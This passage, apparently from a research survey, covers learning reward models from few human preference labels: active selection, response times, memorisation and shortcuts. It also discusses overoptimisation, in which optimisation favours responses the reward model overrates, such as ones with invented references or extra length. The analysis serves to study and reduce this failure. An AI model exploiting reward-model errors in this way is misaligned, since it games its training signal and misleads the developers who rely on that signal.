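| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | Below 0.001 |
| Normal approximation around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Many samples of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | Below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Randomly switching off parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Three of the five methods clearly benefited from active selection, but PreferenceEKF did not. With active selection, it scored 0.05 higher than the five separate networks, so even with random pairs it was about 0.04 ahead of them. Replacing the networks with a better model therefore helped more than actively selecting their pairs.

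When crowdworkers provided the labels, none of the five methods did better with active selection than with random pairs, and none predicted the labels well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* suggests that the crowdworkers had different preferences, which a model of a single person's reward can't capture. Careless labeling could produce the same result, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

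The simulated judge had one fixed reward function and drew its labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which the learners also assumed. It picked the worse option in roughly 5% to 15% of comparisons, but its error rate at each difference in reward matched the rate that model predicts. When two options were nearly tied, its choices were random, with nearly even odds, so they average out, but human choices in such cases may depend on layout, wording or fatigue.

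Real preferences also rarely fit the model exactly. The reward that a misspecified model converges to depends on which pairs people compare, and active selection changes which pairs those are. The model may become more accurate on the unusual pairs selected for labeling and less accurate on ordinary ones. This problem doesn't arise with a simulated judge whose preferences the model can represent.

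Active selection did help with Zhao and Jun's crowdworker labels. Those labels may be unusually favourable, because Anthropic found that its crowdworkers' choices on helpfulness followed the logistic curve almost exactly. The linear head also started from pretrained language features, while the robot models had to learn their features from 68 comparisons. Developers can check whether active learning works for their own labellers by using part of their labelling budget for random pairs and comparing the two resulting models on a random test set.

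### What response time adds

A choice shows which response a person prefers but not by how much. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, so the time they take may help to estimate its strength.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a *drift-diffusion model* from psychology to connect the two. It assumes that evidence for one option builds up at a steady rate proportional to the reward gap, with random fluctuations on top. The person chooses when the total reaches a fixed threshold for either option. The resulting choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If we measure time in units of the average decision time for a tie, the reward gap is

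gap = 2 × (average choice) / (average decision time)

where a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1. For example, if people pick A 88% of the time, the average choice is 0.76. If they also take 0.76 units of time on average, the gap is 2.

The last column of the table follows from the variance formulas that Sawarni and colleagues derive, applied to repeated labels on a single pair.

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Average decision time | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
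|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 | 15 |

Decision times add no information for near-ties but a lot for clear preferences. When nearly everyone picks the same response, the choices no longer show how large the reward gap is, but decision times keep falling as the gap grows. For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimated weights grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if we use only choices, but only linearly if we also use decision times. If this model of decisions is right, developers could learn reward gaps from easy pairs, where people make fewer mistakes, and depend less on near-ties.

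To use the formula, we need the average decision time for each pair, but most pairs get only one label. We can train a second model to predict the time, but if its prediction is 10% too high, the estimated gap will be about 9% too small. Sawarni and colleagues reduce this problem with the loss

(choice − ½ × rough gap × (observed time − predicted time) − ½ × new gap × predicted time)²

The rough gap comes from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. If the predicted time is 10% too high and the rough gap is 20% too small, the new gap is only 1.8% too small, because the two errors multiply. If the rough gap is correct, an error in the predicted time does no harm on average. Sawarni and colleagues also prove guarantees for more flexible rewards, including neural networks, where errors in the predicted times again have only a second-order effect.

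Their method had lower error than using choices alone in every experiment, but all the response times were simulated with the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes. This includes a test on real generated images, where an existing reward model replaced the human judge. The theory also requires decision time that excludes reading time. Reading time may be short and nearly constant for two images, but reading two 300-word answers takes over two minutes at 250 words per minute, and small differences in reading speed could completely hide the decision time.

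### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* makes the weaker assumption that, within a group of similar comparisons, a faster choice tends to mean a stronger preference. A group might contain only one annotator's comparisons, so that a slow reader's times are never compared with a fast reader's. The method can use any other sign of preference strength in the same way, such as how many annotators agreed.

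Knowing how strongly someone prefers one response to another can reveal the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C.

Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and fits reward gaps that make this ranking likely. For a group of two comparisons, let s₁ be the fitted gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the stronger comparison, and s₂ the gap in the weaker one. The loss is

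−log(exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)) − log(exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1))

Gaps of s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5 give a loss of 0.78, and swapping them raises it to 1.93. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.60 in both cases because it ignores which preference was stronger. The two losses are identical when a group contains only one comparison, so developers can mix comparisons with and without a strength signal.

On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The reduction was largest when the times had no noise. Another method, which assumed an exact formula for response time, did worse than ignoring the times because it didn't allow for differences in speed between groups.

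The human data came from MultiPref, which has four labels for each pair. Using agreement between annotators as the strength signal raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over the Bradley-Terry model, or matched that model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' own statements about whether a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response times didn't help, possibly because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and give reasons for it, which obscured how long the choice itself took.

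Thirty percent fewer pairs doesn't mean 30% fewer labels, because measuring agreement requires several labels per pair. With 4,000 labels, developers could label 4,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs four times, and the experiment doesn't show which is better. It does show that developers who already have several labels per pair lose useful information if they keep only the majority's choice.

Some of the benefit on held-out MultiPref pairs may have come from reduced overfitting. Even with random strength rankings, the method did better on these pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained for the same three passes through the data. Random rankings didn't help on RewardBench 2, so the gain there probably came from the information about strength.

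### Ratings instead of comparisons

A rating also records strength of preference, but people may use the scale unevenly. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* gives an example in which the average rating is the square of the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.3 become ratings of 0.01 and 0.09, which shrinks the difference from 0.2 to 0.08. With the same noise, telling the two rewards apart takes about six times as many ratings. The paper proves that comparisons have the advantage when ratings are this strongly biased, but finds no provable advantage when both kinds of feedback are equally biased and noisy. In the simple case described earlier, ratings then need fewer samples than comparisons up to a noise variance of 4.

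### Leaving the easy pairs to a machine

Developers can also have a language model label most pairs and ask people to label only those it is unsure about. Suppose the model labels 10,000 pairs. It is right on 95% of the 8,000 it is confident about and 60% of the other 2,000, so 88% of its labels are correct. The developers can afford 2,000 human labels, each with an 85% chance of being right.

If people label the 2,000 uncertain pairs, the share of correct labels rises to 93%. If they label 2,000 random pairs, it falls slightly, to 87%, because they mostly replace machine labels that were better than their own. The gain from targeting depends on people being more accurate than the machine on the uncertain pairs. If those pairs are also hard for people, who get only 70% of them right, the share rises only to 90%.

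This approach can't correct the machine judge's confident mistakes. If the judge consistently favors long answers and users don't, it will confidently pick the longer answer, and people will never see those pairs. Developers can look for such errors by having several people label each pair in a random sample of the confident ones. These labels will mostly match the judge's predictions, but without them developers can't tell when its confidence is misplaced.

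## Does a reward model fitted to few labels hold up on new responses and under optimisation?

A reward model fitted to few labels can predict comparisons like its training data well and still score new responses inaccurately. Optimisation makes this worse because it searches for the responses the model scores highest, including those it scores too high. More comparisons allow more optimisation before quality falls, but this benefit grew very slowly in the best available experiments, which used a larger reward model in place of human judges.

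### What reward models memorise

A reward model can predict a training label because it has learned a general pattern or because it has memorised that pair. To separate the two, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured *counterfactual memorisation*. For each pair, this is

(average probability of the recorded choice if the pair is in the training data) − (average probability if it is held out)

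A pair's memorisation is 0.5 if models give the recorded choice a 90% chance after training on the pair and 40% after training without it, and 0 if they give it 90% either way.

The researchers trained the same one-billion-parameter Llama model on 25 subsets of each of two datasets of human preferences. Each pair of responses was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. PRISM supplied about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 language models, and the English part of Community Alignment supplied 137,000, with all responses from one language model. They held out all of a person's comparisons together, so that a model couldn't learn that person's tastes from their other labels.

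Most pairs were easy to predict even when held out, and few were strongly memorised. Verhoeven and colleagues then estimated how much different features of a pair affected the models' predictions. Larger numbers in the table mean a larger effect.

| Dataset | Feature | Effect if the pair is in the training data | Effect if it is held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which language models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 |
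| PRISM | How strongly people preferred the winner | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| PRISM | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | How strongly people preferred the winner | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Community Alignment | Who gave the label | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Community Alignment | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Their first finding is that the models memorised easy pairs, where people had a strong preference, when memorising difficult ones would have been more useful. But there is another possible explanation for each dataset. For PRISM, the researchers followed Llama 2 in including preference strength in the training loss, which requires a larger reward gap when the preference is stronger. For Community Alignment, they estimated strength from how often different people chose the same response, so a weak preference means that people disagreed about the same responses, and no reward model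 can fit contradictory labels.

The reward models also learned shortcuts specific to each dataset. On PRISM, they learned to recognise the style of language models that people usually liked, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a less popular model's response. This shortcut works on PRISM because popular models often do write better answers, but it could fail on a new language model with an unfamiliar style. On Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on held-out labels from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people joined in a second round of recruitment, so Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the reward models memorised a quirk of how the data was collected. These people may also have had different tastes, and they made up only about 14% of the users.

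Third, the models relied too much on simple cues. On PRISM, length and complexity had more than twice as much effect on held-out pairs as on training pairs. The models tended to favour the longer response unless they had been trained on a label marking the shorter one as preferred. They also favoured responses that did what the user asked, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal.

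The study probably overstates memorisation in ordinary training, because the researchers trained for three passes through the data and held-out accuracy was highest after one. By the end of the third, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The effects in the table are associations, so they don't prove which features caused a prediction. A smaller set of runs with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

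### Several reward functions can fit the same labels

Both datasets are large, and shortcuts should be harder to rule out with fewer labels. Suppose people always prefer the more accurate answer, which is also the longer one in 95% of pairs. A sample of 1,000 comparisons would contain about 50 pairs in which the more accurate answer isn't the longer one, but a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none. Without such pairs, a model that rewards accuracy, one that rewards length and any mixture of the two can fit the labels equally well. Testing on held-out pairs from the same source won't help much, because the length model is right on 95% of them.

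The more features a linear reward model has, the more ways its weights can change without affecting its predictions on the labelled comparisons. With 4,096 weights and 70 comparisons, there are at least 4,026 independent changes of this kind. The starting weights and the penalty then determine which reward function we get.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models trained on large label sets can still rank responses differently. At each model size, they pretrained five networks that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 largest models, with three billion parameters each, averaged 71.4% held-out accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models from different pretrained networks scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to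 different responses more than half the time.

Some of those disagreements could be harmless, with the models choosing between equally good responses. But reward models built on other pretrained networks gave the chosen responses significantly lower scores than the model that had picked them did. Models that shared a pretrained network agreed more, which suggests that they also shared errors.

### Why optimisation selects for errors

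Suppose the true rewards of a language model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score adds an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model picks the better of two random responses 75% of the time. When it picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses, that response's score averages 2.5, but its true reward averages 1.25. The other half of the score is error, because responses with large positive errors are more likely to be picked.

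With errors like these, adding candidates still improves the result. Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 1% of responses contain something the reward model badly overrates, such as an invented reference. These responses outscore all the others, but their true reward is −2.

| Candidates | Winner's score, ordinary errors only | Winner's true reward, ordinary errors only | Winner's true reward if 1% of responses are badly overrated |
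|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −2.0 |

In the last column, quality rises and then falls, which is called *overoptimisation* or reward hacking. The overrated responses appear in only 2% of random pairs, so they barely affect held-out accuracy, but a set of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than best-of-N because it can make such responses common.

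### Early measurements with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

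They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence K, which here shows how far the distribution of responses has moved from that of the original language model. For best-of-N, K = log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. With d = √K, the gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how quickly optimisation improves the responses at first, and β measures how quickly errors offset this improvement. Best-of-N reaches its highest gold reward, α²/(4β), at distance d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both this distance and the highest reward. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

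Larger reward models had a lower β. More comparisons also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, although the researchers found no clean formula for this relationship. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help.

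The threshold of 2,000 comparisons comes from GPT-3-era networks trained in full and shouldn't be treated as a general minimum. Auto-Rubric, described earlier, improved a recent language model's judgments with only 70 pairs.

Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original language model did not improve the gold reward at a given distance. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

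Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

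### A scaling law for comparisons and optimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes the formula for the number of comparisons that Gao and colleagues could not find. In its theory, the rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the original language model is at most

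σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof derives one limit from the data and another from the amount of optimisation, and the smaller limit applies.

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even if we knew the exact rewards of the 2pM responses, we could only pick the best of them, and the highest of m normal rewards averages at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of ignoring the labels.

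A KL divergence of K allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K random responses, which limits the gain from optimisation to σ√(2K). Formally, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and this bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

Neither argument assumes that the labels are correct, so the same ceiling applies to noisy labels. The paper also describes comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling for large M and K. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, noise reduces the gain on small datasets, but this effect fades as the dataset grows.

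The table shows the data limit, in units of σ, when every response suits every prompt (p = 1) and when each response suits one prompt in a thousand.

| Comparisons | Ceiling, p = 1 | Ceiling, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 1.48 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 2.47 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 3.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 3.90 |

At p = 1, collecting a thousand times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by only 38%. At p = 0.001, the increase is 163%, because the first 1,000 comparisons include only about two responses that suit any given prompt. The formula also suggests how much optimisation the data can support. With 1,000 comparisons and p = 1, increasing K beyond log(2,001), or 7.6, does not raise the ceiling.

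The main advantage of a reward model is that it can generalise from one response to similar ones, but the theory allows for this only through p, the overlap between the responses that suit different prompts. If rewards were a weighted sum of ten known features, a few thousand comparisons could be enough to score any number of new responses accurately, and the data limit would not apply. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the formula describes real reward models.

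### Testing the law from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

The paper's experiments used reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each reward model, they varied the number of candidates in best-of-N and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to these peaks, using ten dataset sizes for each kind of reward model.

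For the smallest model with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, against 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. √(log M) explained 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 97.2% for the largest. The results were almost the same when the researchers replaced best-of-N with a method that favours high-scoring responses more gradually, as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does.

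These fits are strong evidence for diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Over this range, √(log M) and log M are almost linearly related, so they are hard to tell apart from the data. For the smallest model, the difference was not statistically significant. Each curve also had a free starting point and slope, so the fits don't test the height of the ceiling or the predicted 38% rise.

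Developers would also gain less than the peaks if they used too few or too many candidates. The researchers chose the number of candidates by looking at gold rewards on the test prompts, which developers can't do without human judgments of the optimised responses.

The noisy runs used labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. √(log M) still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation. For the smallest model, log M fitted slightly better, but again the difference was not significant. The largest model had no noisy run.

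In all of these experiments, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels and judged the results in place of people. It had one fixed standard and the noise in its labels was random, so the experiments leave out the disagreements and consistent mistakes found in human labels. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment also doesn't capture the gap between what labels record and what people want. We don't yet know whether the same law holds for human preferences.

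### What ensembles and pessimism recover

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, as in the ten-model average that Wang and colleagues used to adjust labels. Suppose that, in the earlier best-of-16 example, half of each model's error variance comes from errors that all the models share. Averaging five models then reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6 and raises the winner's true reward from 1.25 to 1.40. Even an unlimited number of models would raise it only to 1.44, while a perfect model would raise it to 1.77.

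Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. They made the models' scores comparable with a penalty that keeps the average score of the two responses in each training pair near zero. PerSPL, the personalised method described earlier, uses the same kind of penalty.

Ensembles did better than single models, especially when the members came from different pretrained networks, as we would expect if models from the same network share more errors. The judges were PaLM 2, a language model, and a larger reward model trained on the same data, so the study doesn't show how much people would have noticed the improvement.

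The ensembles did not eliminate overoptimisation, because all five reward models had learned the same errors. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long.

An ensemble can also be pessimistic, giving a response a lower score when its members disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues tried subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average, and taking the lowest score, which worked less well than their other methods. Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic method for linear rewards that instead considers all the weights compatible with the labels. This protects against having too few labels, but Eisenstein and colleagues note that such methods don't account for uncertainty in the pretrained features. If none of the features can distinguish a real reference from an invented one, every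 compatible set of weights will make the same mistake.

### Why accuracy can fail to predict the final result

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor guide for reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training also depends on *reward variance*, which measures how much the scores differ among the responses that the language model is likely to write. If those scores are nearly equal, training has little information about which responses to make more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

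(reward variance)^(−1/3)

In this invented example, A is the best response and C the worst. The language model writes A and B about half the time each, and C one time in a million.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.01 | 1 |
| Score of B | 0 | −1 |
| Score of C | −1 | 0 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.000026 | 1 |

The first model ranks every pair correctly but gives the two common responses nearly the same score. Ignoring other factors, its minimum training time is about 34 times that of the second model. The second model's only mistake involves a response that the language model almost never writes. For best-of-N, the first model would be at least as good as the second, because only the order of the scores matters.

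Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, which isn't true of a real language model, but they report supporting experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training with a substitute reward model worked better than training with the true reward, because the substitute had higher reward variance. Reward variance also depends on the language model, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work badly for another.

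Accuracy can also be a poor guide to best-of-N performance. Li and colleagues trained linear heads to judge image captions, and a head's benchmark accuracy did not predict how much it improved the choice among 16 responses. They then retrained the head on 3,462 pairs of the language models' own outputs, labelled by automatic checks. The captions it chose had a hallucination rate (mentions of objects that aren't in the picture) 5.1 points lower than that of the language models' default captions. Yet its accuracy on one benchmark was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two earlier heads. The same kind of check supplied the caption labels and measured the improvement, so the captions may not have been better in other ways.

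Li and colleagues recommend testing how well a reward model picks the best response from those written by the developers' own language model. Developers could have people compare the reward model's choice from 16 responses with a random one from the same 16. With 100 comparisons on different prompts, the standard error of the win rate is at most 5 percentage points, so even a small number of labels can reveal a large failure.
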